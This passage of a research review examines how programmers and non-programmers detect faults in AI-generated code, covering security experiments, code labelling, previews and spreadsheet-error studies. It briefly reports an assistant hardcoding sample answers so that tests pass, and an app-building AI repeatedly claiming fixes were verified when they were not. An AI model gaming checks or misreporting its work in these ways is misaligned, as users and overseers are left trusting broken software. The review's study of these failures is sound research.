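These ratings don't show whether participants caught more errors. Horowitz and Heer had no comparison group and did not report how many errors people found or missed. They note that participants discovered the blank line, but not how many did or whether they would have found it with their normal precautions. Some participants usually test a dangerous script by making it print its commands instead of running them, which might also have revealed the problem. They also recruited through social media and acknowledge that this probably attracted people sympathetic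 to the project.

A person can reasonably give a sandbox full marks even if it doesn't help them spot mistakes, because it makes mistakes less harmful. One participant said it let him "be aggressive" when experimenting. That benefit depends on the sandbox working, and the ShellVis prototype had a serious gap. A script could still change a real file by using its full path instead of a path relative to the current folder. ShellVis didn't isolate network requests either, so a script could still send a deletion request to an outside service. Horowitz and Heer say the prototype isn't ready for users who may not know about the gap in its file protection.

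Participants also pointed out that the slider shows only one round of a loop at a time. If a script handles 200 files and gets one wrong, the user may never look at that file. Horowitz and Heer suggest showing many rounds together or adding small charts that make unusual rounds stand out.

### Building games with a preview

Balepur and colleagues studied a situation closer to everyday vibe coding. Thirteen computer science undergraduates used VibeJam, a research platform with an AI agent and a live preview, to build 22 browser games. They sent an average of about 13 prompts per game. For comparison, the same agent built games without a person, either from a single prompt or with seven further prompts based on its own suggestions for improvement.

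Two of the paper's authors scored the games for enjoyment, creativity, style and how well they followed the task. Even the lowest-rated student games scored higher than the agent-only games on enjoyment, creativity and style. Most games in every group followed the task perfectly. The two scorers often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.23, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

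The students clearly improved the games, but the experiment can't show how much the preview helped, because all the students had it and they also contributed ideas and tastes that the agent lacked when working alone. The scores didn't include the number of faults, so an enjoyable game with a broken high-score table could still have done well. In a separate pilot, five students with AI coding experience reported that testing a website in VibeJam was easy, which is evidence about convenience, as with ShellVis.

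VibeJam could support a better test because it is open source and records users' prompts, edits and decisions to accept AI-written changes. Researchers could plant faults in apps and compare groups who have the preview with groups who don't.

### Judging programs with and without running them

People can be poor judges of whether code will run. *SCCGBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written code that contacts web services, compared two people's judgments of whether 100 pieces of code could run successfully with machine checks. The judgments, made by inspecting the code, matched the checks only 55% of the time, barely better than chance (kappa 0.05). The judges tended to overestimate how much of the code would run. They agreed closely with each other, so a second opinion would have done little to expose their mistakes.

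The same people did much better with specific questions. When they checked whether the code contacted the right server, used the right address on that server and sent the right type of request, their combined judgments agreed closely with the machine results (kappa = 0.90). Running a program can quickly show whether it starts, but *SCCGBench* did not test whether watching the code run made people better at judging whether it did the right thing.

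People may also learn something about a program before they decide to run it. In *Prompt Programming* (2025), students solving problems with AI could choose whether to run the generated code. They ran it about 65% to 70% of the time, and were much more likely to run correct code than incorrect code. *Prompt Programming* interprets this as evidence that students assessed the code first. A preview that starts automatically removes this decision. If students usually decide by reading the code, they might read less with a preview, as participants in LEAP's pandas task did with live values. Nobody has shown whether that would make their final judgments worse.

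In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) collected judgments from people who could run AI-written programs. Their website gives the same request to two anonymous models and shows the results side by side. Users can try both programs and edit the code before voting for one, calling a tie or rejecting both. In five months, the researchers gathered more than 14,000 conversations from over 500 internet addresses. They argue that people need to see code run to judge it reliably, and give the example of two photo-gallery websites whose code looked equally reasonable but whose pages differed greatly in quality.

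We can't tell from Zhuo and colleagues' data how much running the programs improved people's judgments. They ranked the models using 4,731 votes and excluded every conversation in which nobody ran the code, so they had no group that judged by reading alone. The votes also measured preference, so a better-looking program could win even if it gave wrong results.

The researchers asked 15 AI models to predict the human votes, first from the code alone and then with the results of running it, such as screenshots and text output. Thirteen models agreed with people more often when they had the results. GPT-4o improved from 54.6% to 63.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 56.7% to 62.3%. Two versions of InternVL3, an open model that can read images, became less accurate, and the larger one fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. These models are now old, so newer ones may use screenshots better.

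A model that agrees with people more often doesn't necessarily judge programs better. The voters had seen the programs run, and a screenshot gave the model some of what they saw. If a polished page misled the voters, a model that made the same mistake would count as accurate.

Experiments that score AI reviewers against known answers avoid this problem, but their results are mixed. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) summarises two from the same year. In one, five of six AI reviewers rejected fewer acceptable code changes when they received official test results instead of unchecked evidence, and two then judged every change correctly. In the other, telling two AI judges that all tests had passed did not significantly change their decisions. Unlike a preview, official tests come with the expected answers, so they check the program's output as well as run it.

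## Experiments on reading generated code and judging its security

People who can read code can check it for mistakes as well as run it. Researchers have tested how well they find mistakes when an AI wrote some of the code. Many of these experiments concern security, where a successful run is especially weak evidence because insecure code often works correctly for honest users.

### Two early experiments that disagreed

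The first tests examined AI suggestions without human involvement. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found security flaws in about 40% of the suggestions that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, made in situations where security mattered (cited in Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, *Lost at C*, 2022). Because programmers can reject or repair bad suggestions, two teams then tested whether people who used an assistant produced less secure code.

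Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks. Two-thirds were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. Of the 47, 33 could use an assistant based on codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, and 14 could not. Everyone could run their code and search the web. The version published in 2023 gives these shares of fully secure answers:

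| Task | Language | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas | C | 21% | 14% |

People with the AI assistant did worse on every task except the one in C. In the encryption task, about half of them wrote insecure code, compared with 14% of those without it (p = .017). Some used ciphers that swap one letter for another, which are easy to break. In the database task, many built the command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. This allows SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a command instead of a name.

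These results are less firm than the paper's summary suggests. The comparison group had only 14 people, so each one accounts for seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues adjusted for participants' backgrounds and for testing five tasks at once, the assistant's effect was not significant on any single task, and it narrowly missed significance across all five together (p = .056). The paper also gives two figures for SQL injection in the comparison group, 7% in the text and 21% in a table. The difference from the assisted group's 36% is significant if the correct figure is 7%, but could easily be chance if it is 21%.

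Sandoval and colleagues found no such harm. They gave 58 people, nearly all of them students, two weeks to complete a shopping-list program in C. Half received short suggestions from code-cushman-001, a less powerful OpenAI model, as they typed. Three of the researchers then read all the code together and recorded its security bugs.

Severe bugs per line of code were slightly less common in the assisted group. The study's often-quoted 10% is the largest increase the researchers were prepared to tolerate, not an increase they observed. Their test ruled out an increase above 10% among functions that compiled (p = .04), but narrowly missed ruling it out among functions that also passed basic tests (p = .06).

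### Why the results differed

Differences in language and task explain part of the disagreement. Perry and colleagues found no clear harm in C either. Their assistant often answered requests for C code in JavaScript or Go, and no participant copied its output directly for that task. Their other tasks had obvious solutions that worked but were unsafe, and the assistant often supplied them. The shopping-list task required careful memory handling, which the students also got wrong without help.

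Participants also used the assistants differently. Perry and colleagues' participants could request a whole answer and paste it in, while Sandoval and colleagues' assisted students still wrote 60% of their code themselves. Those students introduced 63% of the bugs, so their own lines were about as likely to contain a bug as the AI's. The participants' backgrounds probably explain less of the difference in results, since both groups were mostly students. However, two weeks leaves far more time for checking than two hours.

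The results also depend on how security was scored. Perry and colleagues judged whether each answer was secure, while Sandoval and colleagues mainly counted bugs per line. In Sandoval's study, the assisted students completed more of the program, producing 204 functions that compiled, with 451 severe bugs, compared with 139 functions and 290 severe bugs in the other group. Severe bugs per function were therefore almost equal (2.21 and 2.09). The per-line rate is a fair measure of how carefully people code, but the total matters more to someone worried about how many flaws end up in finished software.

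Sandoval and colleagues also traced one kind of bug, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. The final code of 24 assisted students contained this bug, and in 17 of those cases it had first appeared in an AI suggestion. Once the bug was in a student's file, the model often suggested it again. One student received 20 suggestions containing the bug, accepted ten, and submitted a program with five instances. Students could read every suggestion before accepting it, but this evidently didn't filter out a mistake the model kept repeating.

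### Trust and skipped checks

On all five tasks in Perry and colleagues' experiment, people with the AI assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among participants whose encryption code was insecure, those with the assistant rated how securely they had solved the task at 3.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.0 for those without it. But only two people without the assistant had insecure answers to that task, so the 2.0 average is weak evidence about programmers in general.

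Some participants put off checking or relied on tests that couldn't expose the problem. One wasn't sure about a detail of the encryption key and said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". Another received message-signing code that failed to run because a line was missing. They used the error message to work out the line, wrote some tests, and submitted the code when it passed. The code signed messages correctly but was insecure. The most common flaw in that task was a poor source of random numbers, which would not stop a signature from working.

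Checking the code may also have been difficult. In an earlier experiment by Vaithilingam and colleagues with 24 programmers, most preferred Copilot to ordinary code completion, but many struggled to understand and debug the code it generated. The programmers didn't finish significantly faster with Copilot, and Sandoval and colleagues mention a suggestion that debugging may have used up the time saved on typing.

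Perry and colleagues reported in a 2022 preprint that participants who trusted the AI less and worked more on their prompts wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities. In the published version, AI-assisted participants who wrote secure answers to the folder task rated their trust in the AI at 1.5 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for those who wrote insecure answers. In the encryption task, 20% of participants who adjusted the model's temperature, a setting that controls how varied its output is, gave insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who left it alone. Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from anything the AI had written.

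Distrust may not have made the code safer. Participants rated their trust after finishing, so those who knew enough to spot a bad suggestion would have ended up with both safer code and less trust. Perry and colleagues also acknowledge that people who adjust settings may simply be more comfortable with programming tools.

### Professional programmers and a newer assistant

Few studies of how people program with AI have focused on security. *Understanding the Human-LLM Dynamic* (Etsenake and Nagappan, 2024) covers 88 user studies, only six of which focused on code security. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, one of the most informative later experiments, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 professional developers through a freelancing website and gave them Copilot running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

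Each developer wrote two pieces of Java, one with Copilot and one without AI. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop program count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. The researchers told everyone in advance that they would judge the code on security as well as whether it worked.

| | Connection, Copilot | Connection, no AI | Gmail, Copilot | Gmail, no AI |
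|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a working program | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 | 20 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Average time | 14 minutes | 26 minutes | 23 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Wrote fully secure code | None | None | None | None |
| Recognised that their code was insecure | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Copilot made the developers faster and, in the Gmail task, about twice as likely to produce a working program. It had no significant effect on security. In the connection task, for example, 18 developers with Copilot and 19 without it used an outdated encryption standard or failed to specify a safe one. Nobody in either group made the program check that the name on the server's digital certificate matched the name of the intended server.

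The results confirm that programmers overestimate the security of their code, but they don't show that AI is the reason. Most participants were confident in their code with or without Copilot, so overconfidence is clearly common without AI. Somewhat fewer recognised their code as insecure when they had used Copilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. Perry and colleagues may have found a real effect of the assistant that this experiment was too small to detect, or one that depends on the participants and tasks.

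The experiment also could hardly have shown Copilot making security worse overall, because every program failed its strict standard. A program failed if it lacked any one of several protections. A more lenient standard might have separated the groups. Mousavi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Asare and colleagues, in which 25 students and professionals worked on two C problems. Copilot improved security on the more complex problem and made no significant difference on the simpler one. The evidence since 2022 therefore doesn't support a general rule that assistants make people's code less secure.

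But faster programming can put more insecure software into use. In the Gmail task, 20 people with Copilot produced a program that ran, compared with ten without it, and all of these programs were insecure. Developers can't easily release a program that doesn't work, so if Copilot helps twice as many people reach a working version without making it safer, the number of insecure programs ready for release may double.

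### Asking the assistant to check again

Only two of the professionals deliberately raised security in their prompts to Copilot. Five others mentioned it, but they had copied the wording from the task description. One of the two asked for a security review of working Gmail code, received several sensible recommendations, and finished the task without acting on them.

The other developer told Copilot that it was a security expert before asking for the connection code. The code in its first answer accepted every certificate, so an attacker could have impersonated the server. The answer included advice to replace that part before real use. When the developer asked Copilot to "double check", it replaced the unsafe code with proper certificate validation.

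Mousavi and colleagues then added one more request to each of 38 saved conversations, asking Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption and the one case in which the program accepted every certificate. It added the missing check of the server's name in 42% of cases, and in nearly half of the rest it recommended the check without adding it.

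This is better evidence that further prompting helps than Perry and colleagues' comparison of participants. The researchers added the same request to existing conversations, so differences in participants' skill can't explain the improvement. However, no participant had to read the revised code or decide whether to accept it, and a written recommendation helps only users who follow it.

The extra request was also much less useful for the Gmail programs. Copilot warned about storing passwords and access keys in plain files but didn't mention three other missing protections, including one that stops an attacker from using an intercepted sign-in code. A user could easily mistake Copilot's list of improvements for a complete review. Newer models may find more of these gaps, but the user would still need a way to know whether the review was complete.

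### Knowing that an AI wrote the code

Other experiments have tested whether programmers check code differently when they know it came from an AI. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people from a university, mostly students, three small Java projects containing faulty code from Copilot. The researchers told half the participants where the code came from. All participants could run the code, use a debugger and ask Copilot for help, while an eye tracker recorded what they looked at.

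Participants who were told that an AI had written the code fixed 57.7% of the 12 bugs on average, compared with 44.6% for those who weren't told (p = .042). The informed group did better on eight bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. Their eyes also rested on the screen for longer in total, about 254 seconds per task compared with 207, and they reported more effort. Of the 14 people who weren't told, 11 never realised that an AI had written the code.

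Participants in both groups often looked back and forth between the code and its comments, which mostly contained the prompts given to Copilot. Several said they compared what someone had asked for with what the AI had written. Tang and colleagues conclude that informed participants paid more attention to the prompts, but the evidence for this is unclear. They report that the informed group spent more time on code relative to comments, which would suggest the opposite, and the difference wasn't significant at the 5% level (p = .093).

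The result supports telling people when code comes from an AI, though even the informed participants left more than two in five bugs unfixed. It doesn't show how much better they became at spotting mistakes, because the figures don't separate bugs they never noticed from bugs they couldn't repair in the 20 minutes allowed for each project.

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, separated the effect of labelling code as AI-generated from the effect of the code's quality. They showed 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations four short Python files and marked some sections as the work of a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI. People had written all of the code before October 2021. The researchers swapped the labels between participants, so some saw a section with the AI label and others saw it without.

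The practitioners looked longer at code with the label. For one 25-line section, the average increase was about 15 seconds, or 60%, but there was little difference for very short sections. Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eyes jumped about the same distance between stopping points with and without the label. Shorter jumps would have suggested closer, line-by-line reading.

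The extra time may have helped people find faults. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier eye-tracking research in which people who looked longer at faulty code tended to find more bugs. Their own experiment agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that a label makes people look for longer. It doesn't show whether they also catch more mistakes, because Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not measure how many people found them.

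The practitioners also disagreed about what to look for. Twenty said they had reviewed all the code in the same way, and 12 said they had applied different criteria to the labelled parts. Those who trusted AI more expected few logic errors and focused on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less focused on whether the code did the right thing. A label may therefore lead some reviewers to check the logic more closely and others to check it less.

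Khojah and colleagues included the prompt in the label, and seven of the 32 reviewers treated it at least partly as a requirement to compare with the code. The prompt served as a kind of test oracle because it described what the code was supposed to do. It can only help reviewers check requirements that someone wrote down, though, and few of Mousavi and colleagues' developers had asked for security.

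Labels that identify AI-generated code may become less useful as agents write more of the code. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of coding-agent sessions with real users, found that in 41% of cases the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that users saved to their projects. When almost all the code has the same label, reviewers can't use the label to decide where to look first.

### Reviewing changes with help from an AI

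Many software teams have someone other than the author review each pull request, or proposed change, before it becomes part of the project, and AI agents now submit pull requests too. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) cites a study of 157 open-source projects in which people accepted 83.8% of the pull requests written with Claude Code, a lower share than for those written by people. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether reviewers rejected the right changes, because a project can turn down good code for reasons other than quality and accept code with a hidden flaw.

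AI can also review code. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis* (2025) describes a study at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the game company Ubisoft. A tool based on GPT-4 suggested review comments, and human reviewers decided which to accept. The accepted AI comments were as likely as human comments to lead to further changes in the code. Because people had already removed the comments they considered unhelpful, this result reflects the combination of AI and human judgment more than the quality of the AI's comments alone.

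*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) summarises research on AI code reviewers. An analysis of more than 22,000 AI comments on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, found that comments were more likely to lead to an edit if they contained a specific code change. Other studies found that AI reviewers could reduce manual work, but sometimes added more comments without making reviews faster.

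None of these findings shows whether people catch more faults with an AI reviewer's help. A programmer may edit code after a comment about naming but miss a security flaw nearby. The comments might also lead reviewers to check only the places the AI mentions and assume that the rest is fine. This would be an error of omission, a form of automation bias.

Some indirect evidence suggests that reviewers redirect their attention in this way. Khojah and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers who believed a machine had written a change looked less at the code and more at its tests. This is a sensible use of time if the tests are good, but if they cover only ordinary use, as in the signing task, reviewers may miss the same flaws as someone who only runs the program.

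Researchers could test whether AI comments narrow reviewers' attention by planting several faults in a code change, having the AI comment on only some of them, and comparing how often reviewers find the others with and without the comments. Studies of accepted comments and later edits can't answer this, because they don't record faults that nobody noticed.

### What reading catches and what running catches

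Reading can expose code that gives the right result for the wrong reason. In one of Tang and colleagues' projects, the program had to find the path with the lowest total through a grid of numbers. Copilot had written the answers to the sample problems into the code instead of computing them. Running the samples would therefore suggest the code was correct, but several participants noticed the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in it and wondered why they were there.

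The connection program that accepted every certificate also looked normal in an ordinary run, because it connected to the intended server just as a secure version would. But a reader who knew Java could see that the method for checking certificates was empty. A SQL injection vulnerability is also visible in the code, where the program joins a visitor's text to a database command, but adding a student with an ordinary name doesn't reveal it.

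Missing code is harder for readers to notice. All 44 developers in Mousavi and colleagues' study left out the check of the server's name, and the omission made no line in their programs look wrong. Some flaws also depend on two distant parts of a file. In Sandoval and colleagues' study, one student submitted a function, identical to an AI suggestion, that copied an item's description into a fixed amount of memory without limiting the description's length. The function passed the basic tests, and to find the fault by reading, the student had to connect the copying line with a maximum length defined near the top of the file.

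Running code is better than reading it for finding faults that are hard to picture. In another of Tang and colleagues' projects, Copilot put a calculator's buttons in the wrong places, which is obvious on the screen but tedious to work out from the layout code. One participant said they usually ran a program like this before reading it. An error message immediately revealed the missing line in the message-signing code, and in the LEAP experiment the program's intermediate values drew attention to ties that some people had missed. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study alternated between reading the code and running it, which they did about seven times per project on average.

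A programmer can also find many security flaws by running the code, if they know what to try. Typing part of a database command into the name field can reveal SQL injection. A tester could expose the missing name check by setting up a server with a valid certificate for a different name and seeing whether the program still connects. But someone who thinks of that test already knows the program needs the check, and could look for it in the code instead.

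## Studies of people who cannot read code

People who can't read code have to check software using their knowledge of what they asked for and, in many cases, of the work the program is supposed to support. A sales manager who can't read Python may still notice that a forecast doesn't account for Christmas. Studies of such people have had very different results, partly because what the participants had to check and how much time they had varied widely.

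### Marketing professionals and AI data analyses

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development to find faults in eight AI-generated data analyses. All ten had a degree and used marketing data at work at least once a month, but none had professional experience in programming or data science. The analyses all used the same table of 27 weeks of sales and marketing figures for a hypothetical television company.

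The AI was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. For each request, it wrote and ran code and then described its methods and results in ordinary language. Participants saw only the description. Virk and Liu corrected it by hand where it didn't match the code, so the remaining flaws lay in the AI's approach, and a careful reader could in principle find them. They sorted the flaws by the kind of knowledge that would reveal them:

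| Request | Flaw in the AI's analysis | Knowledge that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the sales gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | Tested only $1,000 | Data science or general critical thinking |
| Adjust marketing to maximise sales | Treated a competitor's online advertising as something the company could change | Marketing |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | Ignored holidays | Marketing |
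| Find what drives growth over several weeks | Compared sales only with the same week's marketing | Data science |

The participants had good reasons to be careful. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's methods in their own words before criticising them. The base pay was $8, and the three best performers received another $6.

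Even so, the group didn't consistently detect any of the flaws. Many were found by only one person, and all ten people missed some that Virk and Liu considered safety-critical, meaning that they could lead to a bad decision. In the task about maximising sales, for example, nobody noticed that the AI considered only levels of marketing that the company had tried before, even though the company could also spend more on advertising than it ever had. Noticing this didn't require any knowledge of statistics.

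Most participants also failed to notice that the analysis of sales peaks left out holidays, although they knew marketing well. They found it easier to criticise what the AI had done than to notice what it had left out. When the AI had to invent new variables that might predict sales, nobody named one it should have added. Programmers overlook omissions too. In Mousavi and colleagues' experiment, all 44 developers left out the same security check.

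The participants found many real flaws, about 72% of which involved technical content. People without training can therefore question some technical decisions, but the participants also made mistakes. One wanted the AI to use more data for testing its model than for training it, which is the reverse of normal practice.

Some participants wanted something more concrete to judge. A chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results". In that task, the AI had evaluated its sales forecast by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales, which came to about 133,936,095. The square root, about 11,573, shows roughly how large the errors were in the same units as sales, but a reader would still have to compare it with a normal week's sales to judge the forecast. A chart of predicted and actual sales would have shown the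 errors directly.

### When more information helped less

Virk and Liu suspected that people overlooked the AI's decisions because the decisions were buried in paragraphs, or because readers couldn't think of anything the AI might have done instead. For a second survey, they recruited 18 people who met the same criteria. Each person judged four analyses that Virk and Liu had split into clearly separate steps, and four that also listed two alternatives for each step.

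In the pricing task, 5 of the 10 people in the first survey had noticed that the AI tested only one price. With separate steps, 8 of 9 noticed. With steps and alternatives, 4 of 9 did.

The alternatives were often about statistical technique. For the sales forecast, they included gradient boosting regression and support vector regression, with the strengths and weaknesses of each. The flaw in the pricing task was much simpler. The request mentioned a range of prices and the AI had tried only one, which was easy to see when the steps were separate. The alternatives added text and raised a harder question, whether another method would have been better. Virk and Liu suggest that this overwhelmed people. The alternatives may also have made the AI's choice look like one of three sensible options, though the survey didn't test this.

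In four other tasks, however, the people who saw alternatives found by far the most flaws. They found flaws that the alternatives didn't hint at, so seeing alternatives may just have encouraged them to think harder. In other cases, readers missed a shortcoming even when an alternative directly indicated it.

These differences could easily be due to chance. If 12 detections were spread at random among 18 people, a split at least as uneven as 8 and 4 would occur about 13% of the time. The comparison with the first survey is even weaker, because the AI wrote new answers for the second one.

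The surveys also can't show how well people judge correct work, because every analysis had at least one flaw. Distrusting everything didn't count against a participant, so Virk and Liu couldn't measure under-reliance. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes than Llama-3.1-70B, but the remaining ones might be harder to spot.

Participants didn't run any software, which is the main limitation of this evidence on how users check runnable artifacts. They couldn't, for example, enter a price of $900 to see what happened to sales. If the AI had built a small pricing tool that gave the same answer for every price, a marketing manager might have noticed within a minute. But a working tool with a tidy chart might have made the missing holidays even harder to notice than the text did.

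### A teacher who tested her own app

Two reports from 2026 describe what a non-programmer can achieve by using an app repeatedly. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes an app for managing school trips. Cristina Mancas, a primary school teacher in Bucharest with no background in software development, built it with Christian Mancas, a database specialist. They worked entirely in Romanian and used Google AI Studio, a Google service that writes and runs apps.

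The teacher wrote most of a detailed specification, and the specialist added four technical requirements. For example, the specification limited classes to 10–27 pupils and required pupils to be at least six years old when they enrolled. About seven minutes later, the AI had built an attractive app, filled it with plausible Romanian schools and pupils, and reported that the app met all the requirements.

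Mancas and Mancas then tested the app for more than 24 hours and found many faults. The calendar control refused birth dates before 2013, but a user could type in any date, including one in the future. When someone changed a birth date, the pupil's age stayed the same. The app accepted a school trip in the year 1. In two financial tables, the headings were one column to the left of their figures.

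In the second report, *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging*, Mancas and Mancas (2026) describe how they got these faults fixed. They sent the AI a list of bugs and requests, then tested every item on the list in the new version, along with anything the AI had added. They repeated this until every item passed, then tested the whole app again in case a repair had broken something else.

The two people couldn't rely on the AI's own account of its work. After the first list of corrections, it reported that everything was "fully implemented, verified and successfully compiled", but the app still accepted impossible birth dates, and their database program, Microsoft Access, couldn't open the backup files. After the second list, the AI again said all the corrections were complete and verified, but users still couldn't copy selected cells from reports. The third version passed nearly all the tests.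 In total, the AI worked for a little over three hours and the two people for more than 56.

Much of this was possible because the written specification gave them a list of rules to check, and so served as a test oracle. Knowledge of the job filled some gaps in the specification. For example, anyone who works in a school would know the unstated rule that a class can only go on trips during its own school year. The teacher was also better prepared than most beginners, because she was a skilled user of Access applications and had made more than 20 artifacts during an online AI course.

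The database specialist did about a fifth of the testing. He checked the database structure, the queries and the backups, and spent about four hours building his own version of the app as a benchmark. When he tried to load the exported database into other programs, he also found what may have been the most dangerous fault, an instruction the AI had added to delete related records automatically. With that setting, deleting one county would also delete its towns, schools, classes and trips, which could mean hundreds of records in seven other tables.

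A teacher could find such a fault by deleting a county in a test copy and checking the other lists, but she would first have to suspect that the deletion might affect them. The repair was also hard to judge without technical knowledge. The AI replied that it had removed the instruction from the exported file, but that alone wouldn't change what the running app deletes.

One determined teacher, with expert help, found and removed many faults in the app. This does not establish Mancas and Mancas's conclusion that even non-developers can obtain a bug-free app this way. Nobody planted faults in the app, so we don't know what share of its faults the testing found, and the two stopped asking for changes partly because they had a deadline. The specification also didn't cover who should be able to see the data, so an app could pass every test based on it and still show pupils' names and birth dates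 to strangers.

### Job knowledge and programming knowledge

Users can judge a result from what they know about their job, but programming knowledge helps them predict where software is likely to go wrong. Anyone who knows about school trips can tell that a trip in the year 1 is wrong, but to find the fault they also have to try an absurd date, or type a date by hand when the app offers a calendar. People can learn such habits without learning to code, but they need some understanding of databases to suspect that a deletion will spread to seven other tables.

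Virk and Liu's participants also knew their jobs, but they had to apply that knowledge to an unfamiliar statistical method. The teacher could apply hers to particular pupils, classes and dates. This may explain why she did better, but she had also written most of the requirements herself, had far more time, and worked with a specialist. The studies therefore don't show that running software is better than reading about it.

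Programming knowledge seems to help even when users cannot see the code. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, 100 university students used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, to copy or extend small apps. Besides the live preview, they had a working sample app to explore, which gave them an unusually good reference for correct behavior. In all but 3 of 300 submissions, the student had tried every relevant feature of the sample.

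Their apps still scored only 0.45 out of 1 on average. Students who did better on a test of computer science knowledge also made better apps (r = 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This relationship was weaker but still significant after the researchers accounted for general reasoning ability (r = 0.28). The researchers suggest that computer science may teach people to break a problem into parts and describe it precisely. It may also teach them what to test, but the scores can't show this because they don't separate faults that students missed from faults they saw and couldn't get the AI to fix. Several students ran out of time close to a correct solution.

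Students who used language models more frequently tended to make slightly worse apps (r = −0.26), perhaps because weaker writers rely on these models more. All the students had taken an introductory computer science course, so the experiment can't show how people with no such training would do.

### Spreadsheet errors and overconfidence

There is a much longer record of non-programmers checking spreadsheets. A spreadsheet shows a formula's result as soon as the user enters it, much as a live preview shows a running app. The user can also click on a cell to read its formula, which gives them more information than someone who sees only an app's screen.

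People who inspect spreadsheets still miss many errors. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reviewed nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, who found an average of 60% of the errors. In a study by Anderson, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 planted errors. Fewer than 60% caught even the simplest ones, and nobody found all 14. For three of the errors, the detection rate was below 10%. Panko warns that people are especially likely to overlook omissions, as Virk and Liu's participants did.

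In a study by Galletta and colleagues, people with more spreadsheet experience inspected spreadsheets faster but didn't find more errors. Working in a team did help. In one of Panko's own experiments, individuals found 63% of the errors and teams of three found 83%. If every error were equally hard to find and the three people worked independently, a team would find about 95%. The shortfall suggests that people tend to miss the same errors.

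These errors end up in spreadsheets that organisations use. Panko combined several sets of close inspections, mostly by commercial auditors, of 85 working spreadsheets in total. The inspectors found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets.

People who build spreadsheets are also far too confident in them. Panko (2008), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, asked business students to build a two-year income statement and then estimate the chance that they had made a mistake. The 35 students who worked alone estimated 18% on average, but 86% of them had made one. Students in groups of three estimated 13%, and 27% of the groups had made a mistake. Panko later showed one class the results and asked those who had worked alone to raise their hands if they thought their income statement was correct, and well over half did.

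In a second experiment, 55 students each built two spreadsheets. Their average estimate of the chance of an error fell from 49% before they started to 38% by the time they finished. Panko had expected this, because people notice and correct some mistakes as they work and may conclude that they are good at catching them. Someone who prompts an AI until the preview looks right has a similar experience. Some of the extra confidence is reasonable, because each correction improves the result, but people don't see the mistakes they miss.

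Panko warned about half the students that 80% of earlier students had made errors on one of the tasks and 40% on the other. About seven of the students who received the warning (25%) got both spreadsheets right, compared with about two of those who didn't (7%). The difference is statistically significant only in a one-tailed test for improvement (z = 1.78).

Even the students who received the warning were too confident. After finishing, they estimated a 43% chance of an error in each spreadsheet. If errors in the two spreadsheets were independent, that implies about a 32% chance that both were correct, but 25% of these students got both right. Students without the warning estimated a 31% chance of an error, which implies a 48% chance that both were correct, but only 7% got both right. The warning brought confidence much closer to the actual results, mostly by improving the spreadsheets.

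A general warning may be less useful than a figure like Panko's. Virk and Liu told participants that the AI often made mistakes, but the participants still missed most of the mistakes. Many vibe coders also know about the problem already. In a survey for *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), people at all levels of experience agreed that AI-generated code can look correct and then misbehave. Nobody has compared the two kinds of warning directly. A product could give a specific figure only if its maker had measured how often similar apps fail.

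Appearance also affects trust. Panko describes an experiment by Reithel and colleagues in which people compared short and long spreadsheets with good and poor formatting. They were most confident in the long, well-formatted ones, although a longer spreadsheet has more places for an error. AI tools can produce large, polished apps in minutes, so their users may make the same mistake.

The students in Panko's experiments were judging their own work. People may be more suspicious of an AI's work because they didn't do it themselves, or less suspicious because they assume the AI knows more than they do. We can't determine which from the spreadsheet results.

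### Non-programmers testing a running app

*AppLooper* (He, Liang and Liang, 2026) studied people who tried out running apps before deciding whether to release them. Of the 30 participants, 20 didn't describe themselves as computing students or professionals, and the group rated its programming experience at 1.5 out of 5 on average. Each person proposed an app, and two AI systems each built it. One paired a coding agent with an independent evaluator. The other, AppLooper, added agents that imitated users, ran further tests and compared the app with the owner's requests.

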